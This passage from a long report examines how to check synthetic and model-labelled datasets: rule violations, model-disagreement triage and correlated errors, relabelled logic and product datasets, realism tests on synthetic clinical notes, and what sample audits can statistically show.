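This is reassuring about unmatched patients but provides little evidence about impossible ones. In a dataset with enough columns, almost any invented patient will differ from every real one in some detail, and most of them could still exist. If a dataset has no men with breast cancer, the definition puts an invented man with breast cancer in the same category as a woman with prostate cancer. Pilgram and colleagues did not count impossible patients separately, partly because writing the rules for each dataset would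 have required a lot of domain expertise.

The effect on predictions could also be estimated for only 20% of the trained generators, because the share of unmatched patients varied too little in the rest to show a trend. Training on synthetic data did make predictions worse, but the share of unmatched patients didn't explain the loss. With one common type of prediction model, the median drop in AUROC compared with training on real data ranged from 0.016 to 0.187, depending on the dataset.

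Other researchers have tested directly for impossible records. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes the usual measure, the constraint violation rate, which is the share of records that break at least one rule. For example, a patient's lowest recorded haemoglobin can't be higher than their highest.

Generators often break rules this simple. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) tested five generators on six datasets. On one dataset, more than 95% of each generator's records broke a rule. The team then added a step that changes each offending value just enough to satisfy the rules. This removed every violation and improved the synthetic data by up to 6.5% on measures of usefulness for training and resemblance to real data.

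A record that has been repaired to satisfy the rules may still be unrealistic. Suppose a generator gives a patient a lowest haemoglobin of 12 and a highest of 9. The smallest repair might raise the highest value to 12, which satisfies the rule but implies that the patient's haemoglobin never changed. That may be acceptable for an invented patient, but if the value is a label on a real patient's note, the repair could easily replace one wrong value with another.

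In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026) had language models write the rules as well. Software tested each proposed rule on the real table and kept it only if at most 0.5% of the relevant rows broke it. After repairs, no synthetic record broke any of the rules that applied to it. Models trained on the repaired data did better on real data for four of seven datasets and slightly worse for the other three, by at most 0.042.

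This method saves experts the work of writing rules, but it can't replace their judgment entirely. If a mistake is common in the real table, the software will reject the rule that would have caught it. A pattern can also hold in one hospital's data only because of how that hospital treats its patients.

Removing impossible records seems to have a small and inconsistent effect on average performance. Ye and colleagues' experiment with medical scores suggests that incorrect training labels can matter more.

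Average scores are also a poor way to detect rare faults. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) gives an example from a census table that records each person's education both as a diploma and as a number of years. One generator produced a mismatched pair in 0.009% of rows, or about three in 32,561. The usual quality scores did not show this. An expert who read 500 random rows would have only about a 5% chance of seeing a mismatch, while a one-line rule finds all three. In medical data, a rare mistake like the pregnant woman's ramipril would hardly change an average score but could do serious harm if a model learned from it.

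### Tests for a whole population

Some faults, like the penicillin allergies in the English hospital dataset, appear only across many records. *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to look for such faults. The model searched the web for published rates, such as the share of people with hypertension who also have diabetes. A second search checked each figure, and GPT-4o then wrote code to compare it with the dataset. The dataset fails a test of how common something is if its rate differs from the published one by more than 15%.

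The team tried this on SyntheticMass, a simulated population of Massachusetts residents. Of 73 tests on people with hypertension, 71 failed. A reviewer checked the published figures behind the tests and judged them correct for only 43 tests. All 43 failed, and 40 still failed under the loosest settings the team tried.

Many of the failures may be faults in the tests. In 23 of them, the test found a rate of exactly zero. The tests found no Hispanic patients and no non-Hispanic ones, so either the dataset doesn't record ethnicity in that form or the tests used the wrong codes. They also found nobody taking 10 of the 11 drugs they covered, including common blood pressure drugs such as lisinopril and amlodipine. Girshovitz and colleagues say that such results often arose because the tests used more specific drug codes than the datasets did.

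Other failures may reflect real faults in the data. The tests found no heart failure or stroke among people with hypertension, and the team suggests that the program behind SyntheticMass may not model some links between diseases. But between 90% and 97% of the tests also failed on three groups of real patients, often because people in a research programme or intensive care unit differ from the general population. A failed test is therefore a reason to check the data more closely, not evidence that it is wrong.

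Someone with medical knowledge still has to check the published figures and decide which failures matter, but this is much less work than reading patient records. If each test takes ten minutes to check, which is only a guess, 73 tests would take an expert about 12 hours and cost $1,200, however many patients the dataset contains. The team can then run the corrected tests on every later version of the data for almost nothing.

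## Logic formulas, product labels and radiology reports sent to experts when models are unsure

Rules can catch only the kinds of error someone anticipated, whereas triage by disagreement doesn't require a list of possible errors. Several models, or several runs of one model, answer the same question independently. If the answers match, the record goes into the dataset. If they differ, it goes to an expert. Ye and colleagues used repeated runs of one model this way to find doubtful medical scores.

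If the models dispute more records than the experts have time to read, the team also needs a ranking. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, score each record by how widely the models' votes are spread:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here *n* is the number of models, *p* is the share of models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all labels chosen. D is 0 when all models agree and 1 when each gives a different answer. With six models, a 5–1 split scores 0.25 and a 3–3 split scores 0.39.

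### Mistakes that models share

When all the models make the same mistake, they agree, so no expert sees the record. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often this happens. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 people.

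All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers (29) were wrong. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the share would have been about 0.02%. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

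Triage would still have found most of the errors, but only if an expert read all 681 pairs on which the models disagreed, two thirds of the dataset. The majority answer was wrong on 280 pairs, and at least one model gave a different answer on about 251 of them. People also disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the answers counted as wrong only differed from what most people chose.

Sending uncertain cases to experts works better than letting the majority of models decide. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so at least one must have disagreed with the majority on at least about 90% of the questions the majority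 got wrong.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to find by comparing models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the more accurate two models are, the more often they agree when both are wrong.

### Wrong formulas in FOLIO and MALLS

FOLIO and MALLS are datasets of English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal language that software can reason with. People wrote FOLIO, which had 1,430 conclusions, each paired with one of 487 sets of premises, when Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *FOLIO* (2022). GPT-4 generated the sentence-translation pairs in MALLS, and *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models* (2023) calls them "silver" to distinguish them from "gold" human data. The current version of MALLS has about 28,000 pairs, including 1,000 human-checked pairs set aside as a test set.

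In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (June 2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues reported errors in about 42% of the formulas they examined from each dataset. Two reviewers trained in logic had checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. The MALLS items came from the test set that people had supposedly already checked, so the earlier check had either missed or introduced many errors.

One MALLS sentence reads "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." The original formula was:

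∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)))

This means that every relaxing vacation has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, which is the wrong way round. A quiet week at home could be relaxing without either. The corrected formula is:

∀x (Vacation(x) → ((BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)) → Relaxing(x)))

A syntax checker would accept both. In FOLIO, 29 of the 117 faulty formulas had syntax errors, such as a missing bracket or a misspelled symbol, as did 3 of the 42 in MALLS. The others were well formed but had the wrong meaning.

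The similar error rates don't show that people and GPT-4 were equally accurate, because about a quarter of the FOLIO items are stories of around six sentences, and one bad sentence makes the whole item wrong. If each faulty item had only one bad sentence, 18% of FOLIO's sentences would be wrong, compared with 42% in MALLS, where every item is a single sentence.

Brunello and colleagues then tested three models against the original and corrected labels. They counted a model's formula as correct if a solver could prove it equivalent to the reference.

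| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Scores rose by 11 to 23 points on the corrected test, although the models had not changed. The wrong labels had also hidden most of the difference between models, and Gemma's lead over Qwen on FOLIO grew from 3 points to 16 after the correction. Some of the increase in scores may have come from the corrected list of symbols that the new test also gave the models. Nobody trained a model on the corrected formulas, so the experiment did not measure downstream performance.

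### How much reviewing the framework saves

Brunello and colleagues also built a framework that uses one model's answers, instead of a vote, to choose which formulas a person should read. The model receives the sentence, the formula and the permitted symbols, and answers "yes" (correct), "no" (incorrect) or "?" (uncertain or ambiguous). For "no" and "?", it also writes a replacement, which goes into the dataset unless a reviewer changes it. The reviewer starts with any unreadable replies, then reads the "?" records, the "no" records and finally the "yes" records.

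A reviewer correcting the original formulas in random order would have to read 76% of either dataset before 90% of its formulas were right. With Gemma, the reviewer would have to read about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS.

Much of that saving comes from the model's replacements rather than its choice of records. In MALLS, accuracy has to rise from 58% to 90%. Reviewing 5% of the items can add at most 5 points, so Gemma's replacements must have supplied at least 27 of the 32 points. A fairer test of the ordering is to have Gemma write every formula from scratch and the reviewer read them in random order. The reviewer then has to read 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS, so the framework still saves a lot of reading.

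These tests simulated a reviewer who never missed an error and was never swayed by Gemma's replacement. Real reviewers would do worse. For 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, the two who checked the datasets initially disagreed about whether the original formula was correct. The amount of review also depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the reviewer had to read about 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS, even with the prompts that worked best overall.

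On this task, Gemma answered "yes" for about half the records, and over 97% of those were right. Brunello and colleagues recommend checking this accuracy on a small sample before using the framework on new data.

### A panel of models for product labels

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used a panel of models to check wholly synthetic records. They generated 12,726 product descriptions in Spanish, French, Italian and German, modelled on real products. Each description comes with one claim about the product and a label for that claim. If the text describes a laptop stand with a silver finish, the claim that it is silver would be labelled "correct", the claim that it is black "incorrect", and the claim that it weighs 1.2 kg "unknown", because the text gives no weight.

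Seven models judged each claim with three different prompts, which gave 21 votes. When the majority matched the original label, the team accepted the record without human review. An expert decided the other 1,416 records, or 11.1% of the total.

The panel's majority agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, but the design guarantees most of that agreement because, for the 88.9% of records that nobody reviewed, the final label is the one the panel had confirmed. Among the 1,416 records that the expert decided, the panel was right in 786 (56%), the original label was right in 470, and neither was right in 160. If the team had accepted the majority's answer for these records, it would have fixed 786 labels but replaced 470 correct ones with wrong ones.

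| Share of the 21 votes for the majority label | Products | Majority label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 172 (1.4%) | 65.1% |
| 50–70% | 1,198 | 79.5% |
| 70–85% | 1,398 | 91.1% |
| Over 85%, including unanimous | 9,958 | 98.8% |
| Unanimous | 4,612 | 100% |

The 100% figure for unanimous votes also follows from the design. The published shares imply that every unanimous vote matched the original label, so no expert decided any of those records.

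A separate audit provides better evidence. An expert read 400 of the automatically accepted records and overturned 12 of the 300 with split votes and none of the 100 with unanimous votes. The true error rate for unanimous votes could still be about 3%. This expert could see the panel's answer, but anchoring probably doesn't explain the result, because a second expert who couldn't see it overturned only five. Both experts were researchers on the project. From the first audit, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 97.9% of the final labels are right.

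That estimate assumes that the expert who decided the 1,416 disputed records made no mistakes, but experts do make them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 theoretical physics problems and at first marked several correct answers wrong because the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors.

The panel cost $290.50 to run, or about 2.3 cents per product. Scarinci and colleagues don't report the expert's hours. If each record took two minutes, which is a guess, the disputed ones would take 47 hours and cost about $4,700 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. Reading all 12,726 products would cost about $42,000.

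### Why a panel may do worse on clinical data

The product task is unusually easy to check because the evidence is in a short description, each record makes a single claim, and "unknown" is always an allowed answer. A diagnosis can be harder to check because it may depend on findings scattered through a long note and on medical knowledge that isn't in the note.

Models can also repeat the same outdated medical information. If several had learned the old factor for converting methadone doses to morphine, they could agree on the wrong dose, and the record would not be sent to a physician. By Kohli's formula, the 21 votes in the product study were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, so a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

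The panel's most worrying errors were the 235, out of 630, in which it marked a claim "correct" when the text didn't support it. For example, it accepted that a wall clock had no alarm although the description didn't mention alarms. This kind of mistake would be more dangerous in a hospital, where a clinic note might record "no penicillin allergy" because nobody had written anything about allergies.

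Error rates also varied by product, from none for microphones to 14.5% for wall art. A medical dataset could have a similar average and still be unreliable for one disease. A hospital would need to audit its own records on which the models agree, with enough cases of each important condition to detect such a problem.

### Radiology reports and confidence thresholds

*RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) tested synthetic training data and triage on chest X-ray reports. The task was to mark each mention of anatomy and each finding, and to label each finding as present, absent or uncertain. For example, "no effusion" is an absent finding, and "possible edema" is an uncertain one.

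A language model wrote one-sentence reports and their labels, using two or three similar expert-labelled reports as examples. A second model then corrected the labels. The paper describes no expert review of the results. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on real sentences, on the same number of synthetic ones, or on all the real sentences plus about 30% more synthetic ones. The table gives each copy's F1 score on real reports.

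| Type of mention | Real | Synthetic | Real plus synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Finding present | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Finding absent | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Finding uncertain | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The synthetic data did almost as well as the real data, but expert labels were still needed because the generator had used them as examples. Adding synthetic sentences to a full set of real ones mostly made results worse, but they were more useful when real data was scarce. With only 50 real examples of uncertain findings, adding 50 synthetic ones raised the average F1 score over five runs from 0.61 to 0.71.

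Missing labels may explain why the extra data did harm. When Shetty and colleagues searched the synthetic text for terms that experts commonly label, 23% to 53% of the matches had no label, depending on the type. This method overcounts missing labels because it ignores context. A radiologist might still have improved the data considerably by adding labels, but the paper doesn't test this.

For triage, the researchers used models trained on real data, each of which gave a confidence score between 0 and 1. They compared its answers with expert labels on 256 sentences to find the lowest score at which the answers were accurate enough. Thresholds chosen in this way are more trustworthy than a fixed cutoff such as 90%, because a model's confidence can be badly wrong. The measure of accuracy was the match score:

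match score = correct / (correct + extra + missed)

With strict thresholds, 140 of 255 new items were not sent to an expert. Their average match score was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the 115 sent to review, so the scores separated easy items from difficult ones. Some of the 140 still contained errors, which would go uncorrected.

No threshold gave an acceptable score for uncertain findings, and Shetty and colleagues say that every report with such a finding goes to an expert. But their results list a threshold of zero for uncertain findings, which would let them all through without expert review, so it is unclear whether the 140 include any.

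The claimed 55% saving in expert time was calculated rather than measured, assuming two minutes per item and no extra time for the difficult ones that remain. The 255 "reports" appear to be single sentences, since they are half of a 511-sentence test set made from 100 reports. Two minutes is the team's estimate for a whole report, so the absolute saving is probably about a fifth of the 280 minutes claimed. Far fewer than 55% of whole reports would avoid review, because a report would avoid it only if every sentence passed.

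### Experts who revise the instructions

In all these projects, each expert correction fixes one record. He and colleagues instead used expert time to improve the models' labeling instructions. Poulett and colleagues had done something similar with clinicians' comments on synthetic notes, but He and colleagues also measured the gain in accuracy.

The material was transcripts of real mathematics tutoring. The models had to assign each thing a tutor said to one of 29 teaching moves or to none. Two education researchers had written a first set of instructions and then spent six months refining it. For the experiment, six models applied the first version to 6,595 new utterances, and the researchers looked for those on which the models disagreed. The same two experts then tried three ways of resolving the disputes:

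- **Editing:** GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the instructions, and the experts accepted, rejected or changed its edits.
- **Answering questions:** the model wrote questions about the disputed distinctions, and used the experts' answers to revise the instructions.
- **Labelling with reasons:** each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances without seeing the models' answers and explained each choice. The model turned the explanations into instructions.

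The six models then used each set of instructions to label 4,032 utterances for which the experts had already agreed on an answer. The table shows the best version of each method.

| Instructions | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Model's revision alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edit the model's revision | 53.1 minutes | 53.7% |
| Experts answer questions | 179.2 minutes | 60.5% |
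| Experts label and give reasons | 169.0 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts' own six-month revision | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

Editing took the least time but barely improved accuracy. The model had to guess which side of each dispute was right, and the experts saw its guess before giving their own view. Labelling with reasons avoided this anchoring and raised accuracy by 11.5 points, or about 460 more correct labels in the test set. It took the two experts 5.6 hours in total, which is about $560 at $100 an hour. That cost would be the same for a million utterances, whereas the cost of correcting individual labels grows with the dataset.

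The comparison with the six-month revision is less fair. The 300 hours are each expert's own estimate for the whole project, including labelling thousands of utterances. The experts also did the shorter tasks after those six months and could draw on what they had learned. A team without that experience probably couldn't get the same result in three hours per person.

Both experts edited first, answered questions next and labelled last, with a week or two between tasks, so some of the gain from labelling may have come from practice. The study covers only two experts and one project. Even with the best instructions, 35% of the models' labels differed from the experts', so a project that needed accurate individual records would still have to review them.

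## Synthetic patient notes and medical questions: realism tests and sample audits

Reading every record becomes impractical once a dataset has tens of thousands of them. *LusoClin* (Lopes and Félix, 2026) describes a collection of 98,571 synthetic clinical notes in Portuguese. At an assumed three minutes a note, one clinician would need more than 4,900 hours to read them all, at a cost of about $493,000 using the $100 hourly rate assumed earlier. To reduce this cost, some teams ask clinicians whether a few of the records look real, while others have experts approve the model's instructions and then check a small sample of its output.

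### Can clinicians tell which records are real?

In a realism test, experts read a mixture of real and synthetic records and say which is which. In *Patient-Zero*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran one on records from a dataset of 60,000 invented patients with 98 diseases. A language model outlined each disease, a program drew the patient's age, income and habits at random, and the model then wrote the symptoms and test results. They didn't start from any real patient's record.

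Four physicians made 112 judgments without knowing where the records came from. They judged 60.7% of the synthetic records and 75.0% of the real ones to be human-written. If the judgments were split evenly between synthetic and real records, the 95% confidence interval for that 14-point gap runs from slightly below zero to about 31 points. The test therefore can't show whether the synthetic records were indistinguishable from real ones or fairly easy to spot.

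On the same assumption, the physicians were right 57% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Yet they agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another agreement coefficient) of 0.93, so they were probably relying on the same misleading clue.

Lai and colleagues report that the physicians tended to attribute complete, logically ordered records to a person and records with gaps and chaotic formatting to a machine. But real notes are often untidy, because busy people write them for colleagues who already know the patient. One physician complained that a real record mentioned stopping a drug for three days without naming it. A language model has no time pressure and fills in every section, so its records can look more like a physician's idea of a good note than real notes do.

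The Portuguese test had a very different result. Lopes and Félix trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on 1,281 real documents, most of them Brazilian, and had it write the notes. Medical professionals and students then judged whether each of 57 synthetic notes and 14 real ones was real, with two readers per note. Both of a note's readers accepted it as real for only 3 of the synthetic notes, but also for only 2 of the real ones.

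| Test | Synthetic records judged real | Real records judged real | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 60.7% | 75.0% | 0.93 (alpha) |
| Lopes and Félix, individual votes | 25% | 43% | −0.04 (kappa) |

The gap in pass rates between real and synthetic records is similar in both tests, at 14 and 18 points, even though synthetic records from the first dataset passed far more often than those from the second. Much of that difference comes from how suspicious the readers were. A pass rate for synthetic records therefore means little unless the same readers also judge real ones.

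The Portuguese readers were right in 69% of their votes, but they would have been right in 80% if they had called every note synthetic. Their agreement was no better than chance. The comparison was also flawed, because the real notes were Brazilian and the readers came from Portugal. One reader called a real note synthetic because it contained words that were probably Brazilian.

After the test, the team replaced Brazilian expressions, restored missing accents, removed irrelevant text, and then kept only the 54,518 notes that a classifier identified as European Portuguese. These changes made the notes look more authentic, but none of them targeted medical errors, which accounted for 7 of the 41 reasons readers gave for correctly identifying a note as synthetic. Lopes and Félix report no second round of human evaluation, so nobody knows how many errors remain in the released version.

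Automatic measures of realism can mislead in the same way. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the synthetic notes had lower perplexity than the real ones on both models the team tried. Lopes and Félix treat this as a strength of the dataset because other researchers have linked low perplexity to medical coherence, but it could equally mean that the notes are blander than real ones.

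### Realistic notes and correct notes

A realism test is weak evidence that a record's values and label are right. If someone attached the wrong diagnosis to a real note, the note would still pass, because readers judge only whether a person or a machine wrote it. The pregnant woman's note from the beginning of this report could also pass, since a tired doctor might write down its blood pressure, drug and follow-up plan. Even a reader who notices an error can't infer much about who wrote the note, because people make errors too. In the Portuguese test, the other stated reason for rejecting a real note was "medical errors".

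The physicians who rated the Patient-Zero records for quality scored them well above real ones for completeness (4.00 against 3.15 out of 5). For consistency, which is closer to correctness, the scores were 3.90 against 3.70, a difference that could easily be chance. One record of a patient with bacterial meningitis listed fever among the symptoms but left it out of the account of the illness. The physicians marked the record down, and Lai and colleagues added a check that important symptoms appear in both places. That correction came from asking what was wrong with the record, which isn't part of a realism test.

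An older experiment produced the opposite combination, notes that were correct but unrealistic. In *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?*, Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 9,606 hospital discharge summaries from lists of diagnoses and procedures. Four clinicians scored ten of these and ten real summaries on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
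| Common conditions described correctly | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Rare conditions described correctly | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Such a patient could exist | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| The hospital stay is plausible | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Acceptable for clinical use | 2.2 | 4.6 |

GPT-3.5 got the conditions right largely by copying them from its instructions. For example, it wrote of "anaemia, which was unspecified", because the official name of the diagnosis code is "Anemia, unspecified". It also gave impacted ear wax the same prominence as critical illnesses. The clinicians could tell which summaries were synthetic without being told. Current models write much more convincing notes, so the low realism scores are mainly of historical interest.

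Falis and colleagues trained three models to assign diagnosis codes, first on 110,442 real summaries and then on the same summaries plus the synthetic ones. For 114 rare codes, adding the synthetic summaries raised macro-F1 from 6.6 to 11.9 for one model, from 13.9 to 17.7 for another, and from 14.5 to 15.0 for the third. Performance across all codes, weighted by how often each occurs, fell by 0.1 to 1.0 points. No clinician would accept the synthetic notes, but they still improved the models' coding of rare diagnoses, probably because the diagnoses in them were right.

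The Patient-Zero records were also useful for training. Qwen3-8B answered 61.0% of 200 medical exam questions correctly before training on them and 85.0% afterwards. When trained on real records instead, it answered 83.5% correctly, three questions fewer. But Lai and colleagues did not compare records that fooled the physicians with records that didn't, so their results don't show that realism caused the gain. They also acknowledge that their records are idealised and that nobody has tested how this affects a model's performance on messy real notes.

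Realism matters when a model has to work on real text. A realism test before training could have exposed the templates shared by the synthetic cancer notes described earlier. Such a test is a reasonable check on style, but someone still has to check that the notes are factually correct.

### A proposal for regulators

Regulators may nevertheless come to require realism tests. *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* (Guitart, 2026) proposes what drug companies should submit when they want a regulator to accept synthetic patients as evidence. For medical images and clinical text, companies would have to provide expert evidence that the synthetic data are clinically indistinguishable from real data and free of AI-generated artefacts. For images, this would include tests in which specialists try to tell real from synthetic.

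For text, the specific requirements are better than the general standard. Clinicians would look for implausible medicine, harmful inaccuracies and contradictions, which is much closer to expert validation than guessing who wrote the note. Guitart also wants companies to train a model on the synthetic data and test it on real patients. But the proposal doesn't specify how many notes clinicians should read or what error rate would be acceptable, so a company could satisfy it with 20 hand-picked notes.

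Lai and colleagues are more cautious about their own data. They distinguish records that physicians perceive as human-written from records certified to represent real patients, and they warn against using their data in place of real clinical data for healthcare decisions without further validation. This caution seems right for regulators too, because physicians in the test were most inclined to trust tidy records, the kind language models produce most easily.

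The proposal has no official standing. Guitart, who works for an AI company in Barcelona, notes that it reflects one author's industry perspective and that no company has yet tried it in a submission. It mainly covers tables of trial data, which regulators base their decisions on today, and its requirements for images and text are meant for the future.

### Physicians who approve the instructions

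The second substitute for full review uses the experts' time before most of the records are generated. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build a training set of 601,519 medical questions and answers, of which 384,800 (64%) were synthetic. The open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the synthetic part, which consists of exam-style questions, questions based on clinical guidelines, and open-ended case descriptions.

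Four physicians first reviewed the prompts and a sample of the results. Their experience covered emergency medicine, paediatrics, surgery and infectious disease, in Europe, the United States and several African settings. The review led to four changes:

- **Older treatments:** the team refined its rules against "outdated" and "controversial" content, so that they would not exclude standard care in places with few resources.
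- **Context:** each case had to describe how the disease progressed and where the patient was.
- **Misleading details:** the question could contain realistic distractions, but the answer had to rest strictly on evidence.
- **Sources and wording:** the team excluded weak sources, such as the website WikiDoc, and phrasing that assumed an American setting.

A physician correcting records one by one might never have suggested the first of these changes. But the physicians read only three question-and-answer pairs per prompt template. The published prompts amount to three or four templates, which implies that the physicians read about 9 to 12 pairs out of the 384,800 the model eventually wrote.

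Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge that this review limits systematic errors but not errors in individual records. Even the claim about systematic errors is optimistic, because if one in ten records from a template had the same fault, three chosen at random would all be free of it 73% of the time. The physicians would also have to check a sample of the finished dataset to find out whether their changes had worked, and the team reports no such check.

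*LusoClin* shows how a small trial can give false reassurance. Before generating the full dataset, Lopes and Félix had two final-year medical students judge 16 synthetic notes and 8 real ones, each reading half. The team decided the prompt needed no more changes and ran the model for nearly 18 days. The larger evaluation afterwards found medical errors, nonsensical passages and leftover instructions.

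### Answers resampled until they match

As a second safeguard, the Meditron team let GPT-OSS-120B try each question with a known answer up to eight times, until its final answer matched. This removes many wrong answers without any expert time, but a matching answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. A model guessing at random among five options would hit the right one within eight tries 83% of the time. It might then give a faulty explanation for the correct answer, which a model trained on the data would also learn.

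The method also requires the known answer to be correct. Examiners supplied the answers to real exam questions, but GPT-OSS-120B supplied the answers to the questions it invented, so a match on those would show only that its answers were consistent. It is unclear how much the team relied on resampling for invented questions. Open-ended cases have no single answer to match.

The team trained the open model Apertus-70B several times, leaving out one part of the data each time, to measure what each part contributed. The table shows the average score on five medical tests and how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, counting each tie as half a win.

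| Training data | Average test score | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.2% | – |
| Everything | 53.8% | 79.6% |
| Without questions from existing datasets | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| Without synthetic exam questions | 52.7% | 78.7% |
| Without guideline questions | 54.3% | 78.7% |
| Without synthetic cases | 53.7% | 75.5% |

The existing questions contributed most, although they make up only 36% of the examples. Leaving out the 214,654 synthetic exam questions lowered test scores by about one point, and leaving out the 145,681 guideline questions may have helped slightly. The 24,465 synthetic cases contributed the most relative to their number. Without them, the judge preferred the trained model 4 points less often.

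The team never left out all the synthetic data at once, so its total contribution is unknown. The team also didn't train a model on data from the prompts as they were before the physicians' review, which would have shown the review's effect. The scores might also miss dangerous records, because the judge rated the answers it preferred and those it rejected as almost equally harmless, while clinicians found a clear difference. This matters because the synthetic cases cover many more emergencies than the existing questions do.

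### How much a sample can prove

Suppose an expert reads *n* randomly chosen records and finds no errors. The highest error rate *q* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

The left side is the chance of drawing *n* good records in a row. For 70 records, *q* is 4.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of records gives a close estimate, 4.3%. The table applies the formula to a dataset the size of the 98,571 Portuguese notes, again at three minutes per note.

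| Records read, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Faulty notes that could remain | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 22,000 | 36 minutes |
| 70 | 4.2% | 4,100 | 3.5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 980 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 98 | 150 hours |

The size of the dataset hardly affects the error rate a sample can rule out. Reading 300 notes supports the same claim about 10,000 notes as about a million, so sample audits save the most money compared with a full review when the dataset is very large. At $100 an hour, reading 300 notes would cost $1,500, or 0.3% of the cost of reading all the Portuguese notes.

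As with the mismatched census rows, however, a sample can easily miss rare errors. If one note in a thousand recommended a dangerous drug, the Portuguese collection would contain about 99 such notes, but a sample of 300 would have a 26% chance of including at least one. The formula also assumes that the expert never misses a mistake, so the real limits are somewhat higher than those in the table.

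When the expert does find errors, the observed rate needs a confidence interval. The usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share of sampled records with an error. It is unreliable for small samples and for rates near zero, so the intervals below use a refinement called the Wilson interval.

### Seventy descriptions of heart and lung sounds

In *StethoLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 77,027 questions and answers about 16,125 real recordings of hearts, lungs and coughs. GPT-4o and similar models wrote the text from each recording's existing labels, such as "bronchitis" and "wheezing", without access to the audio. One author with clinical training then checked 70 question-answer pairs, ten for each of seven tasks.

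The reviewer found errors in 14 of the 70 pairs, or 20% (95% interval 12% to 31%). If the sample were typical of the whole dataset, between about 9,500 and 24,000 pairs would contain an error. But the reviewer took the same number of pairs from each task, and some tasks are more common than others, so the dataset's true rate could also differ from 20% for that reason.

The figures for single tasks are much less certain. Errors appeared in 4 of the 10 answers to questions that ask which diseases could explain a sound (interval 17% to 69%), and in 1 of the 10 answers for detecting a particular sound. A developer might reasonably suspect the first task needs more review, but ten records per task are too few to estimate how much more.

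Most of the errors were mild. In 11 of the 14, the model had added a plausible explanation that the labels didn't support, such as fluid and collapsed air sacs in a patient with crackles and pneumonia. Two answers mentioned a sound that wasn't in the labels, and one suggested heart valve disease although a murmur was labeled as absent. Counting only these three gives an error rate of 4%, with an interval of about 1% to 12%. Auditors therefore have to define what counts as an error before they report a rate.

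The reviewer compared the answers with the recordings' labels, so the reviewer would not have noticed a wrong label. Wang and colleagues write that they reviewed about 2% of the dataset, which would be roughly 1,540 pairs, but they give error counts only for the 70 pairs. A random sample of 1,540 with the same error rate would have narrowed the interval to 18–22%.

### Why 831 labels are not 831 separate checks

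*DR.EHR* (Zhao, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes how a search tool for hospital records was trained. The researchers split real discharge summaries into 100-word passages, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, listed the diseases, procedures and drugs relevant to each passage, including some it only implied. This produced nearly 86 million labels. A medical student checked all 831 labels from 50 random passages and judged 709 of them (85%) valid.

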